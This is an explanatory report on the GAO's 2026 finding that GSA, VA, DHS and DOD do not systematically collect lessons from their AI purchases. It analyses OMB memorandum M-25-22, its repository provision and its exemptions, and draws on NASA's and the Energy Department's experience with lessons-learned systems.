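# GAO's 2026 finding that US agencies do not systematically collect lessons from AI purchases

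## How US agencies buy AI and who checks them

On 13 April 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of Congress, reported that four federal agencies were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases of artificial intelligence (AI). The four were the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for the whole government, and the departments of Veterans Affairs (VA), Homeland Security (DHS) and Defense (DOD). A year earlier the White House had said that agencies should share what they learn about buying AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reports that officials at all four agencies said they were not prepared to do so.

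GAO defines an AI acquisition as any use of a contract or similar agreement to pay for an AI product, service, licence, development support or testing. For example, the Transportation Security Administration, part of DHS, buys software that compares travellers' faces at airport checkpoints. VA buys software that helps to detect seizures. DOD's Maven system analyses geospatial imagery and proposes possible targets for people to assess. An executive order of September 2026 told agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) notes that the order still kept the existing legal definition.

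### Three offices and their powers

GAO works for Congress and examines how agencies spend public money. Senators Gary Peters and Thom Tillis requested this report. GAO can inspect an agency, publish its findings and recommend changes, but it cannot order the agency to make them. It sends the agency a draft and prints the agency's reply. Afterwards it lists each recommendation on its website with a status, which it updates once it has confirmed what the agency did. Any further pressure has to come from Congress, which controls the agency's money and can call its leaders to explain themselves.

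The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, manages the executive branch for the president. Its April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 sets out how agencies should acquire AI. OMB can direct agencies, while GAO can only make recommendations. But OMB's directions reach the people who sign contracts mainly through policies that each agency writes for itself, and so may not fully take effect. GAO gives the example of VA, which missed chances to save billions of dollars because it had not fully carried out a policy, prompted by OMB, on coordinating its common purchases.

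GSA's influence comes from the contracts it holds. It agrees prices and terms with vendors, and other agencies place orders on those terms. That influence grew in 2025, when the president ordered agencies to consolidate procurement in GSA and to buy commercial products wherever practicable. In July, OMB told agencies to send more of their common, repetitive purchases through GSA. New model text for the procurement rules also requires agencies to use government-wide contracts that OMB's procurement policy office has designated, unless an exception applies. OMB also told GSA to build the website where agencies are to share their knowledge of AI purchasing, although GSA is one of the four agencies that GAO found do not systematically collect lessons from their AI purchases.

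### From requirement to closeout

A federal purchase has three phases. In the pre-award phase, officials define what they need, plan the purchase and prepare a solicitation, the document that invites vendors to make offers. In the award phase, they evaluate the offers, negotiate and choose a vendor. In the post-award phase, which is the longest for most systems that stay in use, they monitor the vendor's performance, administer the contract and eventually close it out.

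For example, VA wanted software that would find signs of suicidal thinking in veterans' survey answers. It researched what was available through GSA's contracts and other sources, then awarded a new contract to a single vendor to develop the tool, the SoKat Suicidal Ideation Engine. Officials later decided that the tool did not improve on existing ones enough to justify the extra cost, and VA retired it in January 2023 without putting it into production.

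Most problems with an AI purchase come to light after the award, when staff use the system, but the remedy often lies in the requirements and contract terms, which officials settle before the award. An agency that discovers in the second year that it has no right to test the system, or to share its outputs with a partner, can try to renegotiate. Fixing the terms in the next contract is cheaper, but a different official may be writing it.

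Agencies buy from vendors in three main ways. One is to sign a new contract under the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. The type of contract depends on how well the agency can describe what it wants. If the requirements are reasonably definite, the contracting officer can agree to a firm fixed price at the outset. If the work is too uncertain to price, the agency may instead reimburse the vendor's costs, within limits. If the agency cannot yet say when it will need something or how much, it can use an indefinite-delivery, indefinite-quantity contract, settling the terms first and placing orders as needs arise. Products and services on sale to the general public qualify for quicker procedures. For example, their vendors generally do not have to supply certified cost data to show that a price is reasonable.

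Agencies can avoid much of this work by placing an order on an existing contract. Agencies across the government can order from GSA's Federal Supply Schedule, a set of catalogues in which preapproved vendors offer goods and services at established prices. Agencies may also have blanket purchase agreements, which fix prices and conditions in advance for things they expect to buy repeatedly.

The remaining route is the other transaction agreement, which falls largely outside the FAR. Congress has authorized only certain agencies to sign these agreements. DOD can use them for research, prototypes and follow-on production. DHS lost its authority in October 2024 and was trying to regain it a year later. These agreements do not always include the standard clauses of a FAR contract, some of which let the government examine a contractor's costs, so officials must decide which protections to write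 in.

The FAR is being rewritten. In April 2025 the president ordered officials to remove most provisions that no statute requires. The council in charge of the regulation first issued replacement text for agencies to adopt immediately, and formal rulemaking is following. Most agencies have already stopped using the older provisions, which were in effect during most of GAO's work. Agencies may therefore need to check procedural lessons from those earlier contracts against the new text before applying them.

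### Four choices that every buyer makes

GAO sorts the decisions in an AI purchase into four independent choices, and an agency makes all four in each purchase.

An AI purchase can start with an agency's need or a vendor's offer. The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, wanted generative AI, which produces text and images, to help local communities draft plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. GSA, by contrast, was buying building maintenance software to track facilities and equipment when the vendor added a customer service chatbot that GSA had never listed as a requirement. An agency that leads the process has time to deliberate and can write terms that fit its needs, but the process may be too slow for a technology that changes quickly. New capabilities arrive sooner when the vendor leads, but they may come without any contract terms about AI, which leaves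 the agency exposed to unexpected costs and to a system that becomes less reliable. An agency that did not set out to buy AI, as with the chatbot, may also not think of the purchase as an AI acquisition when it is time to record lessons from it, a difficulty GAO does not dwell on.

When agencies choose between a FAR contract and another type of agreement, they are mostly weighing safeguards against flexibility. DHS used a firm-fixed-price order to license facial matching software for the whole department. DOD, by contrast, signed other transaction agreements in July 2025 with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Air Force obtained expert help for NIPRGPT, a chatbot similar to ChatGPT, through a partnership intermediary agreement, an arrangement with a non-profit body that connects government with industry and universities. Such agreements can attract companies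 that rarely work for the government and worry about their intellectual property, slow awards or having to set up special accounting systems. GAO has previously found that other transaction agreements carry a risk of less accountability and transparency. That risk matters most for what OMB calls high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on matters such as civil rights or safety. OMB has said that agencies may need more transparency in their contracts for those systems.

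Agencies also choose between a custom acquisition and an established contract. VA's suicide prevention tool was custom work, which OMB considers suitable for a specific mission need that demands close agency involvement. Established contracts are quicker because GSA or another agency has already done much of the negotiating. GSA's OneGov programme gives the whole government access to AI models on terms that GSA has agreed with their developers, and DOD has its own marketplace for emerging technology, Tradewinds. But the buyer gives up some control over the terms. FEMA could not have met its deadlines for the disaster-planning tool with a new contract, so it used an existing one. FEMA officials said that this limited the AI conditions they could include, and that they could not require the vendor to test the tool after the award to improve it.

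GAO comes closest to taking a side on whether to buy AI as a service or as a product. A product is something the agency takes delivery of, such as software. With a service, the vendor provides capabilities and outputs on a continuing basis, often through software that runs on the vendor's infrastructure. Most of the contracts and agreements that GAO examined in depth were for services, and it concludes that a service can often be the better form because AI needs continuing assessment. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems added that results depended more on the quality of the vendor's support than on the quality of the algorithm. GAO does not balance this against the obvious drawback that the agency must keep paying the vendor, and depending on it, for as long as it wants the capability.

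GAO considers it too soon to tell which approaches will best meet agencies' needs in different circumstances, and describes the agencies as experimenting. This is a large part of the case for keeping records, because officials have wide freedom to choose but little evidence to guide them, and that evidence would have to come from the purchases already under way.

### Why AI is unlike ordinary software for a buyer

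Several of these trade-offs would arise with any software. With AI, a test before the contract is awarded may also be a poor predictor of how the system will perform a year later. GAO warns of model drift, a decline in reliability over time. A machine-learning model infers its rules from training data and can fail when new cases stop resembling that data. FEMA staff expected a model that assesses building damage from aerial images to be less accurate in regions that differed from those in its training images.

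One of GAO's reasons for continuing assessment is that AI systems, as federal statute defines them, keep learning from new data. Many commercial models stay fixed between releases, but the material people give them can change, and so can the version the vendor supplies. Testing after the award is justified in both cases because the agency cannot assume that its earlier results still apply.

GSA officials who run USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several chatbots, run a set of performance tests on leading models and compare the results over time, partly to find out whether a new version is worth its often much higher price. A senior GSA official compared the present market to that for search engines in the early 2000s, and thought agencies should avoid committing themselves to a product that a competitor might soon overtake, as Google overtook AltaVista and Ask Jeeves.

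Federal budgeting starts a year and a half before the fiscal year it covers, so agencies have to forecast what AI will be able to do and what it will cost, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank Brookings. A pilot project may be obsolete before it reaches full scale. Brookings also notes that AI systems can be harder to audit than ordinary software. When a database query gives an odd result, administrators can trace the logic step by step. If an AI system suggests denying someone a benefit, the reasoning may be hard to explain or even to reproduce.

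Contract phases also fit AI awkwardly. GAO describes the life cycle of an AI system as design, development, deployment and continuous monitoring, with developers often returning from a later stage to an earlier one. A contract that assumes development ends at delivery gives the buyer no ready way to pay for this further work. AI's pace of change also limits how long a recorded lesson stays useful. Notes on one model's accuracy may be of little use after the model is replaced, while a well-drafted clause on who owns the data should stay useful much longer.

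### How much AI the government uses

The best public measure of federal AI use is an inventory that OMB compiles from agencies' own reports. GAO's statement that use more than doubled between 2023 and 2024 comes from *AI in Action* (Martorana, 2025). Clare Martorana, then the Federal Chief Information Officer, counted more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies. Across the 11 agencies in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the number of uses slightly less than doubled over the same period, from 571 to 1,110. Generative AI uses at those agencies rose from 32 to 282.

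OMB published the 2025 inventory on 14 April 2026, the day after GAO's report came out. It lists 3,611 AI uses from 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 the year before, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services reported the most, with 447, followed by NASA with 425 and VA with 367. PYMNTS's *Washington Is Putting AI to Work Across Federal Agencies* gives a more complete 2024 count of 2,133, which makes the increase 69%, the figure Brookings uses. The lower rate is safer to quote, but even that increase may partly reflect clearer reporting instructions, as Brookings acknowledges. Agencies also differ in what they list and in how much detail.

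Not every entry in the inventory is a working system or a purchase. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818 of the 3,611 uses. Most entries do not identify who built the system. Among the more than 1,600 that do, Brookings found that contractors helped build about 63%, and a higher share, 72%, of those in full deployment.

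Agencies classed 445 of the uses as high-impact, including 215 at VA. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the information about risk controls that OMB requires. Since agencies are falling short on this existing requirement, they may also fall short on any new record-keeping duty.

The inventory also gives some idea of how much agencies depend on particular suppliers. They listed 102 uses that run on versions of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 that involve Anthropic's Claude. GovExec reports that the administration later ordered agencies to drop Anthropic after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. An agency may therefore have to replace a supplier for reasons unrelated to how well the system works.

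AI use has kept spreading since that count. *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement* (Jamison, 2026) reports that in September 2026 more than 70% of staff at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) were using large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The agency had four AI tools available and planned to expand its use of AI.

Contract figures show steeper growth than the inventory does. Dawson, Denford and Desouza, in *Federal AI Spending in 2026*, found that the money agencies had committed to AI contracts rose from $675 million in 2024 to $7.2 billion in 2026. The contracts' potential value, which is their worth if agencies use them in full, rose from $4.6 billion to $91.8 billion. The number of agencies with AI contracts grew much more slowly over the same period, from 23 to 28, according to Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy*.

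DOD held 98.9% of that potential value in 2026. DOD and the intelligence agencies do not have to report to the inventory, so the public list of uses leaves out the department with by far the largest contracts. Potential value may exaggerate the imbalance, since agencies can spend well below a contract's ceiling. DOD held about three quarters of the contracts themselves, 1,319 of the 1,743 that Dawson and colleagues counted.

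## What the White House memorandum asks agencies to do

GAO's case depends on two sentences in OMB's memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), which OMB director Russell Vought signed on 3 April 2025. Most of its 13 pages cover what agencies should write into AI contracts and how they should test what they buy. The two sentences concern the repository, the knowledge-sharing website that GSA was to build.

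M-25-22 replaced M-24-18, a memorandum the Biden administration issued in September 2024. GAO says an executive order ended M-24-18 in January 2025. But Vought's text rescinds it in April, and the OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) also describes M-25-22 as its replacement. The April date is more convincing, because the White House announced M-25-22 as a revision of existing policy. If that date is right, M-24-18 was still in force in February 2025, when agencies signed the last of the contracts in GAO's sample.

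### Aims and contract duties

Vought gives the memorandum three themes. The first is a competitive American market for AI. Agencies should keep their data portable and their systems compatible with other suppliers' products to avoid vendor lock-in, where switching suppliers would cost too much. The second is tracking performance and managing risk, so that systems suit their purpose and keep giving consistent results. The third is cooperation within the agency. Specialists in contracts, cybersecurity, privacy, law and budgets should examine a purchase together, early enough to catch problems.

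The detailed instructions follow the stages of a purchase, and some are much firmer than others. At the start, a team of officials with different expertise lists the risks. The agency must identify the system's foreseeable uses and judge, as far as it can, whether any is likely to be high-impact. During market research, it should ask for demonstrations in conditions close to real use. It should also draw on agencies' existing platforms for sharing knowledge. The solicitation must contain suitable terms on intellectual property and government data.

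Before choosing a vendor, the agency must test the proposed systems as far as practicable. The contract must cover data and intellectual property, privacy, vendor lock-in, continued testing and, for high-impact uses, risk management. It must permanently bar the vendor from using the agency's non-public data to train commercial models without the agency's explicit consent. Independent evaluations must use data defined by the agency, and the vendor should not have access to those data. OMB also encourages agencies to require vendors to meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or to go back to the old version if the new one falls short.

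Under one of the testing terms, contracts must not prohibit agencies from "internally disclosing" how a vendor tests its system or what the tests found. Vought does not mention disclosure to other agencies, although test results would be among the most useful contents of a shared repository. A contract could therefore meet this requirement and still prevent an agency from sharing the results with others considering the same product.

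After the award, an official must authorize the system before the agency deploys it, and the agency must monitor how it performs. Where practicable, the agency should also periodically evaluate whether the system is worth its cost, and set criteria for retiring it. At closeout, OMB tells the agency only to settle its continuing access to data and other products of the contract. OMB does not ask officials to write down what they have learned at either the periodic evaluation or the closeout, though these would be the most natural times to do it.

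### The two halves of the repository provision

Under section 3 of the memorandum, GSA, in coordination with OMB, "will develop" a web-based repository within 200 days, open only to executive branch agencies. Agencies "should contribute tools, resources, and data-sharing best practices" that they have developed for buying AI. Vought's examples include standard contract clauses, the prices agencies have negotiated for common AI systems, and ways of basing contracts on results.

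The memorandum also calls for GSA to plan public guides to buying AI, and for OMB to write "playbooks" on particular types of AI, such as generative AI and biometrics. GSA and OMB can produce these themselves, but the repository depends on what other agencies send in.

The phrase "lessons learned" does not appear in the memorandum. Vought's examples are mostly finished items that another buyer could copy. An account of a failed purchase, such as VA's abandoned suicide prevention tool, would fit the repository's general purpose of sharing "information, knowledge, and resources", but nothing in the list would prompt an official to write one. An agency could also upload a good contract clause without any process for collecting lessons. GAO calls systematic collection "a necessary first step" towards sharing. That is a reasonable inference about how to fill a repository well, but OMB did not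 tell agencies to collect lessons systematically.

### "Should" or "must"

The four agencies were either falling short of a duty or just not doing something they were encouraged to do, depending on how one reads the provision's second sentence.

The text gives some support for a duty to contribute. The provision appears under the heading "Agency-level requirements", in a list that opens with "this memorandum directs agencies to", and its title is "Contribute to a Shared Repository of Best Practices". Read together, these words direct agencies to contribute. A later memorandum, M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, also refers to "the requirements of Section 3(g)", the repository provision (Vought, 2025).

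Neither point is conclusive. The same list of things agencies must do includes the public guides, which are GSA's job, so its headings don't reliably show who is responsible for each item. The later reference to "requirements" is in a footnote about sample contract terms that GSA was developing, and it may concern only GSA's part of the provision.

The memorandum uses "should" for contributions to the repository, which supports reading them as encouraged rather than required. Vought describes the memorandum as containing both requirements and recommendations, and he uses "must" or "shall" for many of the instructions. For example, agencies "must" revise their acquisition procedures and "shall" establish privacy policies. He also set no date or minimum for contributions to the repository and made no official responsible for them.

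OMB also requires agencies to add, at a minimum, internal procedures that let officials review planned AI purchases, convene a team with varied expertise, and ensure that contracts contain suitable terms on intellectual property. These minimum requirements do not include collecting or sharing lessons. This counts against a strict reading of GAO's finding, because GAO faults the agencies for lacking a policy that OMB did not tell them to write.

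A table of required actions at the end of the memorandum includes GSA's duty to build the repository but omits the agencies' contributions. This omission adds only weak evidence that contributions are optional, because the table is not a reliable list of duties. It also omits the deadline for updating agency procedures, which is plainly mandatory in the main text. Its section references are one letter behind as well, so the repository appears under 3(f) instead of 3(g).

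M-26-04, which deals with political bias and accuracy in large language models, offers a better comparison. It required agencies to update their procurement policies by 11 March 2026, and the new policies "must include processes" for users to report outputs that break the memorandum's principles. OMB did not write a similar requirement, with a deadline, for lessons from AI purchases, possibly because it was trying to reduce paperwork. When the White House announced M-25-22, Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed the slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

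On balance, the wording suggests that contributing is encouraged, not required. An agency that has contributed nothing has not broken a rule, but it has ignored the stated wish of an office with authority to direct it, and it would be fair to ask why.

GAO's report is inconsistent about which of the memorandum's instructions are binding, so readers who rely on it alone cannot tell. In most places GAO accurately reports that agencies "should" share knowledge. Elsewhere it describes the sharing as something OMB "directed" and concludes that the agencies "were not prepared to meet this provision", which sounds more like a failure to comply. GAO also understates some requirements. It lists the contract terms on data and privacy among the things agencies "should" include, where OMB wrote "must", and it says that OMB encourages testing before the award, which OMB requires as far as practicable.

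GAO goes further than OMB did by recommending that each of the four agencies require its officials to collect lessons systematically and submit them to the repository. The agencies' own policies would then create a duty that the memorandum does not. GAO therefore has to justify its recommendations by the value of the lessons, not by compliance with the memorandum.

### The calendar

OMB counted its deadlines in days from 3 April 2025.

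| Days | Date | What was due |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 July 2025 | GSA's plan for public guides to buying AI |
| 180 | 30 September 2025 | Start of the rules for new contracts |
| 200 | 20 October 2025 | GSA's repository; each agency's process for standardizing data ownership and intellectual property terms |
| 270 | 29 December 2025 | Each agency's updated acquisition procedures |

The 180-day rule depends on when the agency issued the solicitation, not when it signed the contract. A contract signed in November 2025 after an August solicitation would fall outside the memorandum unless the agency later used an option to renew or extend it. The 44 contracts and agreements that GAO analysed date from September 2018 to February 2025, so none was subject to M-25-22 when the agency signed it. The repository provision has no such cut-off, so agencies can contribute what they learned from older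 purchases, which accounted for most of their experience in 2025.

Agencies had to apply the new contract rules three months before the deadline for updating their own procedures. The repository was due ten weeks before the procedures, so an agency could have had somewhere to send its material before it had told anyone to send it. GAO's check covered agency policies in effect in September 2025, before both deadlines.

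The repository was also due during a government shutdown. The White House list of OMB memoranda includes a notice on the status of agency operations dated 30 September 2025 and another on reopening agencies dated 12 November. The shutdown could explain a delay of several weeks, but not one lasting into the spring.

### What falls outside the memorandum

M-25-22 covers most of the executive branch. It uses a statutory definition of an agency, quoted in the National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Roll Out AI Strategy Plans* (2025), that includes executive departments, military departments, government corporations and independent regulators. The memorandum therefore covers all four agencies that GAO examined, but it has several exemptions, some of which affect purchases in GAO's sample.

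OMB exempts common commercial products with embedded AI from the memorandum. To identify these products, OMB has agencies ask whether a product is widely available to the public, rather than specialized or customized for the agency, and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. Word processing software that uses AI to correct spelling meets both criteria and is exempt. Software that people use mainly for its AI functions is probably covered.

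This distinction is harder to apply to GSA's building maintenance software, which has an added chatbot. The software has a substantial use apart from AI, so its exemption depends on whether it counts as widely available or specialized, which GAO does not discuss. As vendors add AI to more of their existing products, agencies will face the same question in more purchases, and the answer may change during a contract if staff come to use a product mainly for its AI.

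AI for basic research is also exempt, as is AI for applied or experimental research unless the purpose is to develop a particular AI application for the agency. The memorandum would not cover a government laboratory that bought a model to study protein structures, but it would cover a department that paid for research to build its own tool for screening benefit claims. OMB also exempts AI that a contractor happens to use while doing other work, such as a chatbot that helps a consultant draft a report.

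The memorandum's largest exemption is probably for AI that an agency buys as a component of a national security system. By statute, these systems include those used for intelligence activities, for commanding military forces or as an integral part of a weapon, and those that handle classified information. Routine administrative systems, such as payroll, generally do not qualify just because a military organization uses them.

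The memorandum's requirements separately exempt elements of the Intelligence Community, the group of agencies that federal law designates as responsible for intelligence. This exemption covers everything they buy, including ordinary office software.

### Maven and the rest of DOD

These exemptions matter for DOD's Maven system, which the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) runs. Although NGA is part of DOD, it is also in the Intelligence Community, so M-25-22 does not apply to its purchases. If another part of DOD were buying Maven, the system would still very likely be exempt as a national security system because it is used in intelligence and targeting. GAO included Maven in its sample and presents it as one of two purchases whose lessons could help other buyers, but does not mention either exemption.

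At least one of the other three DOD purchases in the sample is probably also exempt. The Army's Cyclops improves targeting for a new combat vehicle, so it looks like part of a weapon. The Air Force's chatbot, NIPRGPT, looks more like an ordinary administrative tool and is probably covered. Project Linchpin, which provides infrastructure and testing for Army AI, could be exempt or covered, depending on the systems it supports.

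GAO's finding about DOD still stands, because the department as a whole is a covered agency and buys plenty of AI for ordinary business. But M-25-22 applies to less of DOD's AI buying than GAO's report implies. DOD holds nearly all of the potential value of federal AI contracts, and an unknown and perhaps large share of that value is for systems the memorandum does not cover. GAO's recommendation to DOD covers lessons from "AI acquisitions" in general, with no exception for those systems, and DOD accepted it without qualification.

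Exempt agencies can still share lessons voluntarily. NGA officials told GAO what they had learned from Maven's early contracts, and GAO published it in an unclassified report, so at least some lessons from buying secret systems are not secret. NGA could also use other agencies' contributions to the repository, because it is open to the whole executive branch, although OMB has not asked NGA to contribute.

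Like M-25-22, OMB's memorandum M-26-04 exempts national security systems, but it encourages agencies to follow its guidance for those systems "to the extent practicable". M-25-22 has no such sentence. Adding one would be a simple way to bring lessons from purchases like Maven into the repository, with suitable limits on classified details.

### Later memoranda

M-25-22 still appears to be in force. It was on the White House's list of memoranda in July 2026, and none of the later titles on that list, which ran to a 24 June 2026 memorandum on cryptography, is a replacement. No replacement seems to have been issued since.

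M-26-04, dated 11 December 2025, "complements" M-25-22, according to Vought. It requires new contracts for large language models to address two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies must also ask vendors for certain documents, including an acceptable use policy and model or system cards, which summarize how a developer trained and tested a model. These documents could be useful in the repository, but OMB does not tell agencies to share them. M-26-04 lapses after two years unless OMB extends it.

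GSA has since changed its own contracting rules. In October 2026, it issued a deviation from the standard acquisition regulation for immediate use in AI purchases (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The deviation does not amend the OMB memorandum.

### Whether the repository exists

No public document appears to confirm that GSA's repository is running. OMB told GSA to restrict access to executive branch agencies, so a working repository could leave little public trace. Still, GSA, OMB and GAO have all published documents where one might expect some sign of it.

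GSA published its plan for complying with OMB's AI memoranda on 30 September 2025, three weeks before the repository required by M-25-22 was due. *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025) describes how GSA records and shares good practice. It lists GSA's inventory of AI uses, its *AI Guide for Government* and its AI Community of Practice, a network that meets monthly and keeps a "shared knowledge repository". It does not mention the repository that M-25-22 requires.

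The community's collection could be the starting point for that repository, but it does not match OMB's description. The community is open to government employees and to contractors who support agencies' work and have a government or military email address. OMB wanted a site for executive branch agencies alone, probably because it might include prices that vendors have agreed with particular agencies, which contractors competing for government work should not see. The community's subject is also broader, since members discuss ethics, data governance and risk as well as purchasing.

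In a footnote to M-26-04, Vought says that best practices, including GSA's new sample terms on AI transparency, "will be made available in a shared repository, when available". He wrote this 52 days after the repository was due. "When available" could refer to the repository, which would mean it was not yet ready in December 2025. It could also refer to the sample terms, in which case the repository might already have existed.

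GSA replied to GAO's draft report in February 2026. In its letter, which GAO reprints, GSA says only that it agrees with the recommendation and has a plan to address it. DHS and VA refer in their replies to a repository that GSA manages, and VA promises to set out what its officials must upload and when. But both agencies were responding to a recommendation that already used those words, so their letters do not show that anyone had logged in to such a site.

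In its report, GAO also does not say whether the repository is open, what it holds or who has used it, though it describes the repository as developed or managed by GSA. In July 2026, GAO's recommendations page still listed all four recommendations as open and gave no information about the repository.

This is a serious gap in GAO's account. If the repository was not running, agencies could not contribute to it, and the first failure was GSA's, under the half of the provision that sets a firm requirement and a date. GAO's recommendation to GSA concerns lessons from GSA's own purchases. GAO does not ask GSA to finish the repository or report on its condition, although the recommendations to all four agencies depend on having somewhere to send the material. Agencies can still start collecting lessons without the repository, and would need to do so before they had much to share. But until GSA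 or OMB says what the site contains, outsiders cannot judge whether a lesson recorded by one agency would reach another.

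## What a lesson learned is, and whether collecting them works

GAO's 2026 report criticizes agencies for not collecting lessons learned but does not define the term. An earlier GAO audit, *NASA* (2002), gives the space agency's definition, which is knowledge or understanding gained from experience, good or bad. NASA also required a lesson to be significant, meaning it has a real or assumed effect on operations; valid, meaning it is factually correct; and applicable, meaning it identifies a specific design, process or decision that makes failure less likely or reinforces a good result.

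Most records of a purchase are not applicable in this sense. The contract file shows what the agency asked for, agreed to and paid, but rarely what its officials would now do differently. An entry in the AI use case inventory shows that a system exists and roughly what it does. Officials use contractor performance ratings to judge a particular vendor, whereas a lesson is guidance that buyers can apply with any vendor.

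Best practices and standard clauses are closer to lessons. A best practice is a method recommended for general use, and a standard clause is contract wording ready to copy. Either may come from a lesson, but a buyer who does not know what problem it solved cannot easily tell when it no longer applies. GAO blurs the distinction by recommending that agencies collect lessons "including best practices involving contract clauses". An agency might therefore submit a set of clauses and leave out the failures that led to them.

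GAO found that none of the four agencies' AI policies contained a formal requirement or process for recording lessons consistently. It also criticized the agencies for not collecting lessons from purchases they had discontinued. Systematic collection therefore means that an agency requires officials to record lessons from every relevant purchase, including discontinued ones, by a set process. An official who writes a helpful memo unprompted has collected a lesson, but not systematically. Systematic collection matters most for failures, which few people will write up unless asked.

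### Five notes from an invented purchase

Suppose a benefits agency buys software to read letters from the public and send each to the right office. The contracting officer then changes jobs and leaves five notes, which a stranger at another agency finds while planning a similar purchase.

| Note | Use to the stranger |
|---|---|
| "The software is a success and staff like it." | Almost none, because there is no decision to copy. |
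| "We paid $40 a month for each of 300 users." | Helpful in a negotiation, but this is a price and not a lesson. |
| "The vendor was slow to answer support calls." | Helpful only to someone considering the same vendor. It belongs in a performance rating. |
| "Involve technical experts early." | Little. The advice is sound, but OMB already gives it. |
| "We tested the software on typed letters. A quarter of our post is handwritten, and the software misdirected nearly half of that. We had no contractual right to a fix, so we paid extra for one. Test on a random sample of real post, and put the right to a fix in the solicitation." | A great deal. The stranger can change two decisions before signing anything. |

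Only the note about handwriting meets all of NASA's conditions, assuming its facts are right. It would help someone buying from another vendor, or buying software to read medical forms instead of letters. But it took the most thought to write, and the officer admits a mistake in it, so a busy official is more likely to write a note like the other four.

A repository can usefully hold information other than lessons, such as the note about price. OMB's examples of what agencies should share include prices.

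### The steps of a full process

GAO's *Telecommunications* (2013) sets out six steps for learning from experience. GAO took them from its own earlier work and from a handbook by the US Center for Army Lessons Learned.

An organization first collects information through interviews, written forms, project critiques or direct observation. It then analyses it to find root causes and recommend action. In the invented purchase, someone would ask whether the handwriting caused the errors or whether the agency's scanner had produced poor images. People then validate the lesson by checking that it is accurate and applies to other projects.

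The organization then stores the lesson where people can search for it by keyword and category. It shares it through briefings, bulletins, emails, training or changes to its procedures. Finally, managers decide which lessons are worth the money and staff, and apply those. Some would cost more to apply than they would save.

GAO's *Project Management* (2018), an audit of the Department of Energy, adds that after acting on a lesson, managers should check whether people changed what they do and whether the change had the intended effect. The Army's handbook similarly says that an organization has to observe changed behaviour before it can say it has learned the lesson.

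These steps come from experienced practitioners, not from a comparison of organizations that do and do not follow them. They are still a useful checklist because an organization can succeed at one step and fail at the next.

GAO's 2026 finding concerns the first step, collecting lessons, and its recommendations also cover sending them to GSA's repository. But GAO did not recommend that anyone check a lesson before submitting it or consult the repository before buying, so all four agencies could carry out the recommendations in full without improving any purchases.

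GAO's *Department of Energy Contracting* (2024) recommended that contract files show how officials had considered earlier lessons, and that the department's process for learning from large purchases include all the leading practices.

### Lessons that people did not write down

NASA already had a rule like the one GAO now wants for AI purchases. NASA told project managers to consult an online database, the Lessons Learned Information System, before major milestones, and to submit any significant lessons of their own. After NASA lost two Mars spacecraft in 1999, Congress asked GAO whether the agency was learning from its failures. In June and July 2001, GAO surveyed all 192 of NASA's programme and project managers, and 115 replied.

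Twenty-seven percent of respondents had not known the database existed. In the previous two years, 43% had submitted nothing to it, while 23% had submitted at least one lesson. Nearly 90% said they knew the lessons from their own programme very well, but nobody said the same about lessons from other NASA centres. Managers learned mainly from project reviews, briefings and conversations with colleagues. These are good ways to learn, but they seldom pass lessons on to strangers at other sites.

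Ten years later, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) found that managers still made little use of the database. The office surveyed the managers of 28 of the 32 science and space flight projects NASA launched between January 2005 and May 2011. Sixteen had used the database, but only six of them called it useful. One manager had found nothing useful but noted that "we were able to say that we had checked this box". Twelve had contributed to the database. Only ten knew of the rule requiring them to contribute lessons, and some of those admitted ignoring it.

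The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so they do not show whether use rose or fell. Both also rely on managers' own accounts, which probably overstate compliance.

The database entries, which do not depend on anyone's memory, also show that few people contributed. NASA added about 21 lessons a year from 2006 to 2009. More than half came from one site, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which had its own process for collecting lessons from all its projects. The total rose to 94 in 2010, but the Kennedy Space Center submitted 78 of those, all about the Space Shuttle.

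NASA had also weakened its rule. Its 2002 and 2005 policies called for collecting lessons throughout a project, for example at major milestones. From 2007, managers were required to record them only when the project closed. On a project lasting many years, the people who made the early decisions might have left before then.

More money did not reliably produce more lessons. Between 2008 and 2010, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory received $70,000 for this work and contributed 35 lessons, while the Glenn Research Center received about $470,000 and contributed five. Part of Glenn's money paid for knowledge sharing across NASA, so the two amounts are not fully comparable.

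The whole effort cost $782,000 in 2011, and the NASA Office of Inspector General doubted that this was a prudent investment. NASA's chief engineer disagreed, and the cost of a lost spacecraft gives that view some support. The Mars Polar Lander, one of those lost, cost $113 million to develop, enough to run the system for more than 140 years at the 2011 rate. Even a little-used database would be worth its cost if it prevented one such loss, but neither audit identifies a failure that it did prevent.

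An agency can require staff to record lessons and still miss the main problem, as the Department of Energy did. In 1997 the department began a project to build a plant that would turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Its cost estimate rose from $4.8 billion in 2007 to about $17.2 billion, and it cancelled the plant in October 2018 after spending nearly $6 billion. The department required staff to record lessons from its large construction projects. GAO found 20 entries about the plant in the department's project database, on subjects such as health and safety and quality assurance, but none dealt with the cost and schedule problems that led to the cancellation.

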